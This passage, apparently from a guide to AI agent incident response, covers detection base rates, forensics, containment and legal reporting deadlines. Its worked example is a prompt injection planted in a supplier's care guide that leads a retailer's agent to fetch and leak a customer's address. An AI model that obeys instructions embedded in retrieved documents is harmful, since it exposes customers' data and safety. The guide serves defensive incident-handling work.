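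Drift measures compare recent inputs or outputs with an earlier baseline. They're useful for noticing a model update that made the agent more generous, but they also pick up ordinary changes. In December, for example, customers ask about gifts and a larger share of questions are about returns, even though nothing has gone wrong.

It's worth paying someone to check a random sample of answers for false ones. If 2% of answers about returns are wrong, a reader who checks 50 of those answers a day has a 64% chance of encountering at least one wrong answer that day (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and about a 99.9% chance within a week. This is slower than a software alert but probably faster than waiting for a customer to discover that she won't get the refund she was told about.

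### The base-rate problem

A detector that seems accurate can still be useless when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious prompts but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It would produce 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Checking all 10,094 alerts at five minutes each would take 841 hours, a full day's work for about 105 analysts.

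Making the classifier more sensitive barely helps. If it caught all 100 attacks, the total number of alerts would rise to 10,099. The false alarm rate matters far more because it applies to about 10,000 times as many prompts. If engineers reduce it to 0.01%, the classifier raises about 100 false alerts and the same 95 real ones. Two analysts could just about check those 195 alerts in a day, and nearly half would be real attacks.

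Showing that a classifier is this good takes a lot of data. If engineers run it on *n* innocent prompts and it flags none, they can be 95% confident only that its false alarm rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To support a rate of 0.01%, they need about 30,000 innocent prompts. They should use their own customers' messages, because a rate measured on someone else's may not carry over. For example, customers who have mistyped an order number often write something like "ignore my last message", which looks a lot like an injection.

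Chen and colleagues measured false alarms in Microsoft's operations, where 11.0% of the generative AI incidents raised by automated monitors were false, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services. These rates are much lower than the 99% in the first calculation, but they are shares of alerts, whereas the classifier's 1% is a share of innocent prompts. For only 11% of its alerts to be false, the classifier could flag no more than about one innocent prompt in 85,000. Detection is easier for Microsoft's monitors because they can use totals. One example in the study raises an alert when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour.

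Alerting on the agent's actions raises the share of alerts that are real. Suppose 100,000 of the million prompts lead to a customer lookup, and a rule checks whether the record the agent requests belongs to the signed-in customer. The rule might fire wrongly 20 times a day, for example because a couple share an account, and ten of the 100 malicious prompts might get as far as requesting another person's record. The SOC then has 30 alerts, a third of them real. The other 90 malicious prompts raise no alert, but they don't reach anyone's data either. These numbers are invented, and the retailer would have to count its own exceptions. The rule works because it compares two customer numbers, which doesn't require interpreting text.

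It can't catch the 90-day promise, which harms a customer without any tool call. Classifiers are therefore still useful, but there are better ways to use them than queuing alerts on every prompt. One is to scan documents as they change. If suppliers and staff change 20 documents a day, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of them raises one false alarm every five days. Scanning might have let the retailer catch the Alder guide before any customer asked about waterproofing. The SOC can also store the classifier's score for each prompt in the trace and consult it only when another rule fires.

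### Who finds incidents in practice

Chen and colleagues examined how Microsoft learned of incidents in its generative AI cloud services, including the Azure OpenAI Service. Their sample contains hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors found the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

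The study gives several reasons for the difference. Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and these didn't always suit generative AI. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents they raised, compared with 74 for other services. And 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. New services of any kind probably have worse monitoring, so some of the gap may not be specific to AI.

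The AI incidents also took longer to mitigate, which in the study means ending the impact on users. They took an average of 1.12 units of time, against 0.65 for other services. Microsoft didn't disclose the length of a unit, but the ratio is about 1.7. (The paper also gives a ratio of 1.83 and doesn't explain the discrepancy.) Within the AI services, engineers dealt faster with incidents that monitors had found, partly because a monitor's alert often includes a link to a troubleshooting guide. The faults that monitors find may also be simpler than the ones people find.

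Bad answers are particularly hard to detect automatically. In a closer study of severe incidents, 14.5% involved what the researchers call invalid inference, where the service returned a result without an error but the content was poor or a content filter malfunctioned. Users often report these incidents first. The researchers considered automating detection by asking the model to judge its own answer, training a second model on examples labelled by people, or checking whether repeated attempts agree. They concluded that none of these methods was both cheap and fully effective.

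This evidence is about a provider and mostly covers breakdowns, not attacks. It ends before agents were common. A deployer has fewer engineers watching and a closer relationship with its customers, so I wouldn't expect people to report a smaller share of its incidents than of a provider's.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. The investigation found three separate faults in the systems that run the models, which Anthropic describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

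*Requests sent to the wrong servers.* From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread traffic among servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

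*Corrupted output.* On 25 August, Anthropic engineers introduced a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to pieces of text that should have been very unlikely. An answer to an English question could have Thai characters in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The error affected three models for between three days and just over a week, until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

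Also in late August, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next piece of text. Engineers removed a workaround added in December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper compiler fault, which made a fast method of finding the most likely candidates sometimes return completely wrong results. Whether the method failed could depend on unrelated operations or on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on 4 September, then did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well.

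Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and had released them to small groups first. The tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Noise could have hidden the first fault, which misrouted 0.8% of requests. If a model gets 80% of the answers right on a 1,000-question test, and each answer is independent, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Misrouting eight of those questions would lower the score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than one standard deviation.

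The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

Privacy rules made the search harder. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't freely read the bad answers that would have helped them reproduce the faults. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many days this added. It was probably not the main cause of the delay, given the noisy tests and the missed connection on 29 August.

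Anthropic's public notice about the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 17 September as the resolution date. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed more sensitive evaluations. It also committed to running quality checks continuously on the live service and building tools to investigate feedback without weakening privacy. It still asks users to report bad answers.

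A deployer might not have learned much from its logs either. The model's name and version stayed the same throughout, because the faults were in the servers and the software around the model. Before 29 August, a retailer that asked Claude the same 100 questions every night would have expected the first fault to affect about one of them each night. To find such a fault, it would have needed to send the provider the text and time of each answer its customers complained about.

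### Privacy and log retention

Incident investigators want complete logs kept for as long as possible, but logged conversations may contain names, addresses and details of health problems. A log of every conversation is a tempting target for thieves, and employees may read it out of curiosity. Data protection law in the EU and elsewhere also restricts how long an organisation may keep personal data.

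OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle the text of prompts and outputs. The default is to record none of it. An organisation can instead put the text directly in the trace, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to testing environments or to storage that meets privacy rules. For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the trace. The SOC can then search the traces freely while far fewer people have access to the conversations.

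The right storage period depends on how long incidents take to be discovered. Suppose the agent tells a customer on 1 November that she has 90 days to return her boots. She tries to return them on 31 December, and the retailer refuses. If the retailer deletes conversations after 30 days, it deleted this one on 1 December and can't check any screenshot she has against its own record. The retailer needs to keep conversations for the 90 days plus some time to investigate, perhaps 120 days.

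CoSAI recommends deciding on retention when designing the system. The retailer's managers, lawyers and engineers might agree on a schedule like this one:

| Record | Storage period | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Traces without text, with customer numbers in coded form | 13 months | SOC and engineers |
| Text of prompts and outputs | 120 days | Two named people together, for a stated incident |
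| Old versions of help pages and care guides | 3 years | All staff |
| Conversations that a customer reports | Until staff resolve the report | Customer service and engineers |
| Traces connected with an alert | Until the investigation ends | Investigators |

Keeping records for thirteen months lets staff compare this December with the last one. The coded form replaces each customer number with a string that software calculates using a secret key. The same customer always gets the same string, so an analyst can still see that the agent looked up somebody other than the person asking. Deleting customer numbers instead would remove the main evidence of the Alder attack. Coding is less reliable for conversations, because customers mention names and addresses in ways that software doesn't always recognise.

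Old care guides contain no personal data and take up little space. If the retailer keeps every version, a trace only has to record the version number, and investigators can recover the injected text long after the conversation has been deleted.

A "report this answer" button solves part of the access problem. By pressing it, the customer agrees to let staff read the conversation, and the retailer gets the text while the details are fresh. Customers can't report leaks they can't see, so an alert should also stop the automatic deletion of any trace connected with it.

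Organisations may also keep only a sample of traces to save on storage costs. If the retailer keeps one in ten at random, it has a 90% chance of losing the only trace of an attack. It would do better to keep every trace that contains a tool call and sample the rest. OpenTelemetry also advises that software which uploads the text separately should do so even when sampling discards the trace.

Finally, the provider keeps its own logs, and the retailer can't extend their storage period after an incident. Before signing the contract, the retailer should ask how long the provider stores them, whether it can get copies, and how quickly.

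## Triage, investigation and notification

When an alert or a complaint reaches the retailer's SOC, the analyst has to judge how urgent it is before she understands what, if anything, is wrong. She also has to save the evidence before a colleague deletes it while cleaning up, and the retailer may have only days to report the incident to an authority.

### Triage questions

The analyst can work through four questions in this order:

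1. *Is harm still happening?* She checks whether the agent has given more answers of the same kind in the last few minutes. If she can't tell, she should assume that it has. Microsoft advises responders to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel, because a faulty AI system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before anyone reviews the first.
2. *Was there an attacker?* An attacker may notice the response, delete traces and come back another way. Signs include a recently edited document, an unfamiliar login or a sentence in the input that gives the model orders. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer for the first few hours, as long as staff handle the evidence as if there were an attacker.
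3. *Which component is involved?* A rough answer is enough at this stage, since it decides whom to call and what to save first.
4. *Whose data or decisions did it affect?* This includes people who acted on a false answer as well as those whose data leaked. If the cause is a document, the analyst can search the traces for everyone whose answer drew on that version of it.

CoSAI uses a different order. Analysts first confirm the incident, classify the attack and find the affected components, and only then consider the people and data involved. If an analyst followed this order literally, the agent could send out more addresses while the analyst was still classifying the attack.

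Noticing when the trouble stops and when it comes back helps answer the third question. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists where each kind of attack persists. The middle column below comes from that list, and the symptoms are what the retailer might see.

| Symptom | Where the attack persists | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The trouble ends with the conversation | Session | The customer's message or email |
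| Different customers get the same bad answer on one subject | Document index | Help pages and care guides |
| One customer gets odd answers in every new chat | Memory | The stored notes about her |
| Database queries continue while the agent is off | Token | The credential and everyone who holds a copy |
| The trouble began with a software update | Update channel | The new library or plug-in |

A fault that affects all customers and all subjects points to the system prompt, the model or the provider's servers.

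### Severity

Microsoft's guidance for incident responders says that the severity of a fault depends on whom it affects, how, and in which domain. Microsoft contrasts a model that gives inaccurate medical information with one that gives inaccurate trivia answers. The technical fault may be identical, but a patient who takes the wrong dose can die, while a wrong trivia answer does little harm.

Microsoft (2024) had earlier applied this reasoning to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own safety rules. It argued that a jailbreak's severity should depend entirely on its effects. The incident is limited if the harmful text reaches only the user who asked for it, and more serious if the jailbreak sets off automated actions or produces something that other people will see.

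Suppose the retailer sorts incidents into three grades. Grade 1 means waking people up, grade 2 means dealing with the incident the same day, and grade 3 can wait until later in the week.

| Incident | Likely harm | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tells one customer that she has 90 days to return her boots | She may lose the price of the boots, unless the retailer honours the promise | 3 |
| A thief downloads 40,000 customer records with the stolen token | Many people face fraud, and the thief may still have access | 1 |
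| The Alder care guide makes the agent give one customer's address to a stranger | She may be in physical danger | 1 |

In the Alder leak, somebody broke into a supplier's account to find out where one particular woman lives. The intruder could be a security hobbyist who picked customer 20417 at random or a violent former partner, and the retailer has to assume the worse case until it knows more. If only one person were on shift, I would call the woman before working on the 40,000 records. A scale based on the number of records would rank the leak too low, alongside the 90-day promise, because each affects one person.

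An incident's grade can change as the analyst learns more. If a check of other conversations shows that 2% of answers about returns are wrong, the 90-day promise becomes a problem for about 200 customers a month and moves to grade 2. If the agent had wrongly said that a waterproofing spray was safe to use in a baby's bedroom, that single answer would be grade 1. When the analyst is unsure, she should choose the higher grade, because Microsoft considers unnecessary escalation a minor problem and late escalation a potentially severe one.

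### Evidence to save before a reset

CoSAI advises responders to make forensic copies before they contain an incident, while Microsoft advises them to stop the harm first. The two conflict only when containment destroys evidence, as clearing the agent's memory does. Sending all chats to staff stops the agent without destroying evidence, so the analyst should do that first, then copy what she needs and let engineers reset the agent afterwards. If the only way to stop serious harm destroys evidence, she should use it and record what was lost.

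| Evidence | How the retailer could lose it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Software assembles the full input for each request and may never store it; a scheduled job deletes the text |
| Raw outputs | The model may never produce the same answer again; the chat history may hold only what the guardrails let through |
| Model and system prompt versions | The provider moves customers to a new release; an engineer rewrites the prompt in a hurry and saves over the old one |
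| Retrieved documents | A helpful colleague corrects the page, or the attacker restores the original |
| Memory | The agent keeps adding notes and condensing old ones; clearing the memory is a common containment step |
| State of the document index | A nightly job rebuilds it, after which the same question may retrieve different pages |
| Tool logs | They sit in other systems, such as the customer database, which may overwrite them after a few days |

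The index, which is the searchable copy of the help pages and care guides, is easy to overlook. Reid may still have every version of every page, but if the index has changed, he can't show why the agent picked care guide 112 that afternoon. He should copy the memory and the index first, because software changes both automatically.

Whoever makes the copies should record the time, the source and their own name, and calculate a hash for each file. A hash is a short string that a program computes from the file's contents. If someone later alters a single character, the program will produce a different hash.

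CoSAI also lists copies of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A retailer that rents its model can't copy the weights, but on the first day it can send the provider the times and identifiers of the affected requests and ask the provider to keep its records of them.

### Replaying a fault that appears in 2% of runs

An engineer who investigates a wrong answer usually starts by asking the agent the same question again. If the agent answers correctly, the engineer closes the ticket as "could not reproduce". LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, suggests searching for old tickets with that label, because some of them may describe real faults.

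Turning off the model's randomness, so that it always chooses the highest-scoring continuation, reduces the variation in its answers but doesn't make them fully repeatable, although many teams believe it does. As LeadDev explains, the provider's servers process several customers' requests together, and the mixture depends on traffic. A different mixture changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they add, the scores can differ in about the fourth decimal place. If two words are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later word depends on that choice.

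The engineer therefore needs enough replays to give a rare fault a fair chance of appearing. If it appears in a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in 2% of runs, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

For a fault that appears in 2% of runs, that means 149 replays. Ten replays give only an 18% chance of seeing it. A quick way to estimate the number needed is to divide 3 by the fault's rate, which gives 150 replays for a 2% fault and 1,500 for a 0.2% fault.

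At five seconds each, 149 replays take about 12 minutes. Reading the answers takes longer, though searching them for any return period other than 30 days would find most of the errors about the returns policy. Before he starts, Reid must disconnect the real tools and supply recorded results instead, or the replays could pay out 149 refunds.

If none of the 149 runs goes wrong, the fault may still be there. Reid's 2% is an estimate, and if the true rate is 0.5%, there is a 47% chance that 149 runs will all come out right. He may also have sent only the customer's question through the system, which would then search the documents again and might return different pages. He should first send the model the complete input from the trace, with the same settings. If the wrong answer reappears, its cause is in that input or in the model.

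### Changing one component at a time

Reid can now look for the cause by changing a single part of the input, keeping everything else the same and counting the errors again. Suppose he gets these results for the 90-day promise:

| Change | Wrong answers in 400 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| System prompt 30 instead of 31 | 7 |
| Customer's stored notes removed | 9 |
| Old help page removed | 0 |
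| Provider's previous model release | 1 |

He uses 400 replays because 149 would too often mislead him. If a change made no difference, 149 replays would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. Testing four changes would give an 18% chance that at least one irrelevant component looked like the cause. With an irrelevant change, 400 replays would contain no errors only about three times in 10,000.

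The results for the system prompt and the notes are ordinary variation around eight. Removing the old page stops the errors, but going back to the previous model nearly stops them too, even with the page still there. The new model probably gives the old page more weight, so Reid should record both the page and the model change as contributing causes. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the factors without isolating one defect, and that the response shouldn't wait for certainty. Reid can get the page corrected today without knowing why the model changed.

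This method can fail when either of two faults is enough to cause the error. If two help pages both contain a promise of 90 days, removing either one leaves the error in place, so neither appears to be the cause. When no single change helps, Reid should start with a bare system prompt, one correct page and no stored notes, check that the errors have gone, and add the other parts back until the errors return.

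The provider may also have changed the model without telling anyone. Reid can test for this by resending 400 complete inputs recorded in October, using the same settings. The original answers contained one error. If eight are now wrong, something has probably changed on the provider's side. It could be the model, the servers or instructions that the provider adds. The model name can stay the same despite such a change, as Anthropic's faults in 2025 showed.

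He should then send the provider the old and new answers, with their times and request identifiers, and ask what changed between the two dates. If the provider has withdrawn the earlier release, the stored answers are the only baseline left. If the provider has no explanation, "cause unknown, began between 28 and 30 October" is a more useful entry in the incident record than a guess, because another of the provider's customers may have noticed a change on the same dates.

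### Research on agent forensics

Agents make investigations harder because one bad sentence can lead to a chain of actions in several systems. Dehghantanha represents such a chain as a graph. Each point is a stage of the agent's work or a state of the system, and each arrow is labelled with the attacker's technique and the condition that made it possible. The Alder attack has five arrows:

1. The attacker edits the care guide, which requires access to the supplier's account.
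2. The retailer's software indexes the new version, which requires that nobody checks incoming guides.
3. A question about waterproofing retrieves it.
4. The model requests customer 20417's record, which requires it to treat the guide's text as an instruction.
5. The database returns the record, which requires a token that works for every customer.

Dehghantanha designed the graph to help engineers anticipate attacks. An investigator can also use it in reverse, looking for a record that supports each arrow. If the SOC has the trace but no login history from the supplier, it can prove the last three steps and probably the second, but it can only guess how the attacker got in. Each condition is also a place where a control could have stopped the attack.

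The survey covers more than 20 studies and reports from 2023 to 2025, mostly about how attacks work and how to defend against them. It proposes measures that investigators could calculate from traces, including the share of an agent's actions that are unsafe and the time it takes to contain an attack. It also discusses whether investigators can trust the logs, since an attacker may try to remove evidence of the attack. The retailer should at least make sure that the agent's own account can't edit or delete its traces.

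An agent's explanation of why it did something is poor evidence. The model generates the explanation when asked, and it may be plausible without describing what happened. CoSAI recommends using the records to answer concrete questions, such as whether an input got past a guardrail, whether the attacker altered a prompt, and whether the output contained sensitive information. It also recommends tracking which user inputs go into later training data. Otherwise, if an organisation trains a model on old chats, the attacker's text could return months after engineers have cleaned the index.

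### AI help with investigations

A long incident can leave the SOC with thousands of traces to read, and it may want to give them to another AI system. Microsoft uses AI when responding to incidents to examine outputs in bulk and summarise the discussion among responders. The best evidence here on how well agents investigate comes from a test on conventional intrusions. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten compromised cloud servers. The researchers had attacked each server over a network, for example by guessing passwords or exploiting a known software flaw, and then saved a copy of its disk. Each model received the disk copy with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to reconstruct the intrusion, assess the server's weaknesses and write a repair plan.

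Security experts broke the task into 280 checkpoints, and three language models graded the answers. The agents reliably found problems that the alerts had exposed, but were much weaker at searching the disk for problems outside the alerts. On average they scored 75.4% for detecting the intruder's malicious files and similar traces, but 58.8% for detecting persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder return after a restart or a password change. Every model did better at detection than at planning repairs. The repair plans often included the obvious first step and left out the rest. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across detection and repair planning. No model both detected every problem and produced a complete repair plan on any of the ten servers.

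These were ordinary compromised servers, many of them running software that mines cryptocurrency for the attacker. None of the attacks involved a poisoned document, a manipulated memory or a model that invented a returns policy, so the results are more relevant to the theft of the token from the developer's laptop than to the Alder leak. Newer models may also do better than those tested. Still, the results suggest dividing the work so that an AI system summarises the alerts and drafts a timeline, while a person looks for what the alerts missed and checks the repair plan.

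This test didn't measure another risk of AI incidents. The attacker's text in the Alder trace could manipulate an AI assistant that reads it, just as it could manipulate a classifier, so CoSAI recommends running such tools in an isolated environment. At the retailer, the assistant should work on copies and have no access to the customer database.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

The table shows the main EU and US rules. It is a guide to which questions to ask a lawyer, and it leaves out many national and industry rules.

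| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Does it cover the retailer's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | The organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data | 72 hours to the authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely; people at high risk without undue delay | Yes, for customers in the EU |
| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity law) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Probably only if it runs a marketplace for other sellers |
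| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 hours, final report later | Probably not, though an app it publishes could count as a product |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | Immediately, once the article applies | No |
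| US state breach laws | Organisations that hold residents' personal data | Varies; often 30 to 60 days where the law sets a number | Only if certain data leak, such as social security or card numbers |
| US securities rules | Companies listed in the US | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | If it is listed |
| HIPAA (US health privacy law) | Healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | No later than 60 days after discovery | No |
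| CIRCIA (US critical infrastructure law) | Organisations in critical sectors | 72 hours, once CISA's implementing rule takes effect | No |

The GDPR's 72-hour notification period starts when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. Regulators take "aware" to mean reasonably certain that the breach has compromised personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the period to 96 hours.

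According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. If the retailer bought its agent as a software product, the seller may have to file a report even when the retailer doesn't.

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, which include those used in areas such as hiring and credit. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One of them, Article 26, will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

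The amendment doesn't postpone Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which is in a different chapter. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious breach of fundamental rights. Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, puts the deadlines at 2 to 15 days. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for the authorities. Article 73 also requires providers to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the cause.

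Commentators disagree about whether Article 73 has begun to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the start. The law firm Steptoe supports this indirectly, saying that the amendment leaves the date unchanged for any duty it doesn't specifically address. Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the delayed rules, but it was writing about the provisional deal that preceded the final text.

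The final text supports the August date, though the duty may have little practical effect yet. The rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that. A provider of hiring software could therefore argue that nobody has to report under Article 73 before December 2027. Relying on that argument after somebody has been seriously hurt would be risky, and reporting is a small burden by comparison.

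Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires the largest model providers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the reports will go to the EU's AI Office when the same company or group makes both the model and the system built on it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

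In the US, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, normally within 15 days. The requirement doesn't apply to businesses that only rent such a model.

### The deadlines after the Alder leak

Suppose the leak happens on Tuesday 1 December 2026, and customer 20417 lives in Dublin.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
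| Tuesday 14:02 | The agent gives her address to customer 31552 |
| Tuesday 14:03 | A rule raises an alert because the two customer numbers don't match |
| Tuesday 14:20 | The analyst reads the trace and confirms the leak; the 72 hours begin |
| Tuesday 14:30 | The agent is off, and staff are copying the index and the traces |
| Tuesday 15:00 | A member of staff telephones the customer |
| Tuesday afternoon | The retailer warns the supplier and the model provider |
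| Friday 14:20 | Deadline for notifying the Irish data protection authority |

The call to the customer has no fixed deadline, but it's the most urgent step. The law requires the retailer to tell her without undue delay if the leak puts her at high risk, and it probably does, because the attacker sought out her address. She may know who the attacker is, and may want to contact the police or stay somewhere else that night. Staff should phone her rather than message her through the agent, and give her facts she can use, including when the attacker received her address.

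The retailer may not know by Friday how the attacker got into the supplier's account, but it should still report on time, because the GDPR lets organisations supply details in stages. If staff find on Thursday that the same guide exposed two more addresses, they add them to the report and call those customers too.

The other deadlines in the table don't apply here. The retailer sells only its own stock, so NIS2 probably doesn't cover it. A shop's chat agent isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, and a name and address alone rarely trigger a US state's breach law. In the stolen token case, if the 40,000 records included card numbers or passwords and some of the customers lived in the US, the lawyers would have to check the law of each US customer's state. A listed retailer would also have to decide promptly whether the theft was material to investors.

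If the breach happens at the provider, the retailer still has to notify the authority, because the retailer decides how its customers' data is used. The provider must tell the retailer without undue delay, and the retailer's 72-hour period normally starts when it is told. The contract should name a contact address that the retailer's staff check at weekends.

### Sharing information with vendors and other organisations

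The retailer should tell the supplier about the Alder leak first, because the attacker may still have access to the supplier's account and other shops may have loaded the same care guide. It should send the supplier the altered text, the version number and the time the file arrived. The model provider needs the request identifiers and the raw output, with the customer's address removed. The provider may be able to find the same instruction in its other customers' traffic, which the retailer cannot do.

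CoSAI recommends sharing wider lessons too, with personal data removed. After an attack, the useful details to share are the attacker's methods and traces such as file names and network addresses. Companies in the same industry often exchange these details through an information sharing and analysis centre, and a common format called STIX lets their software read them automatically. An organisation can also submit a case to the public AI Incident Database, or to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the non-profit MITRE. CoSAI concedes that companies still share too little, partly because removing personal data takes work.

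The retailer should be careful about pasting the attacker's sentence into an email, because if the recipient's AI assistant reads the message, it may try to carry out the instruction. Security staff already break up malicious links so that nobody clicks on them by accident. The retailer can take a similar precaution by describing the instruction in the email and putting the exact wording in an encrypted file, with a warning not to open it with an AI tool.

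## Containing an incident

Warning other companies doesn't protect the retailer's own customers while the agent is still giving out addresses. Switching the agent off would contain the incident but also stop thousands of good answers, so responders usually look for a narrower action that still covers the whole problem.

### Nine containment actions

The table runs roughly from the narrowest action to the broadest.

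| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost to the retailer | Evidence it can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an input pattern | Messages with a known wording | Reworded attacks | Some innocent messages bounce | Blocked messages, if the filter doesn't log them |
| Throttle or suspend a user | Repeated attempts from one account | The same person on a new account | An innocent customer may lose service | The account's history, if staff delete the account |
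| Disable one tool | One kind of action, such as refunds | Answers and all other tools | Staff do that task by hand | Very little |
| Revoke a token | All later use of it, by anyone | Other tokens; misuse of data already stolen | Everything that shares the token breaks | The token's permissions and last use, if staff delete its record |
| Quarantine a data source | Answers based on those pages | Copies in memory or on other pages | The agent can't answer some questions, or guesses | The altered page, if staff delete it |
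| Clear memory | Instructions and false notes from earlier chats | Bad documents, tools and tokens | Customers have to repeat themselves | The notes an attacker planted |
| Require human approval | Harmful actions that the reviewer recognises | Anything that needs no approval | Staff time and delays | None |
| Roll back the model or prompt | Faults that came with the new version | Causes outside the model and prompt | Improvements disappear, including security ones | The faulty version, if nobody saved it |
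| Switch the system off | Everything the agent does | A thief's use of stolen tokens | Staff take over all the work | Temporary files and unsaved logs |

The order is approximate. If the nightly sales report still uses the agent's token, revoking it may disrupt more work than going back to an older prompt.

A narrow action can also miss the attack. In the Alder case, a filter on customers' messages would not have stopped the attack, because the instruction was in the care guide. Suspending customer 31552 would have blocked only one account, and the attacker could have opened another. Disabling customer lookups stops this kind of leak whatever instructions the guide contains, and the agent can still explain how to wax boots. The analyst can then quarantine the guide. In the case of the stolen database token, switching off the whole agent would not stop the thief from downloading records.

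If the agent pays 600 refunds a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one before approving it, the checks take five hours of staff time a day. Somebody who sees 600 similar requests will probably start approving them out of habit. For customer lookups, the approval screen should at least show the signed-in customer's number next to the number of the requested record.

CoSAI recommends different measures for different types of system:

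| Type of system | Containment measures |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | Check inputs, filter content, lower the temperature |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, delete conversation history |
| Model with document retrieval | Quarantine data sources, check what the search returns |
| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check that it has only the permissions it needs |
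| Agent with document retrieval | Combine these measures and secure the connections between components |

The retailer's agent belongs in the last row. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lowering it may make a rare wrong answer rarer, but it doesn't remove an injected instruction and could make the model follow that instruction more consistently.

### Causes that survive a change of model

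Rolling back the model is a single change, and it works if the fault arrived with the new version. But the old model will still receive the same documents, notes and tool descriptions, any of which may contain the attacker's text. A tool description explains what a tool does and how to call it, and the agent's software may load it from another company's server. If an attacker adds an instruction to the description of the order lookup tool, every model the retailer tries will receive that instruction.

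A different model may also ignore the instruction, which would hide the problem. In Reid's replays, returning to the previous release nearly stopped the 90-day promises, although the old help page was still there. If he had done nothing more, the next model could have started using the page again.

Engineers should first save copies, then stop the agent writing new notes, remove the poisoned guide from the document index and only then clear the agent's memory. If they clear the memory while the guide is still in the index, the agent may read the guide again and copy the instruction back into its notes. The index keeps its own copy of the guide until the software rebuilds the index, so deleting the original page isn't enough.

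Stolen credentials don't depend on the model at all, as several hundred companies found out in August 2025.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift, made by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, a service where companies keep customer records and support tickets. The connections used OAuth tokens, which let one program act in another without a password. Drift's systems held these tokens for its customers.

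According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the intruder exported data from many customers' Salesforce systems between 8 August and at least 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed account of its response.

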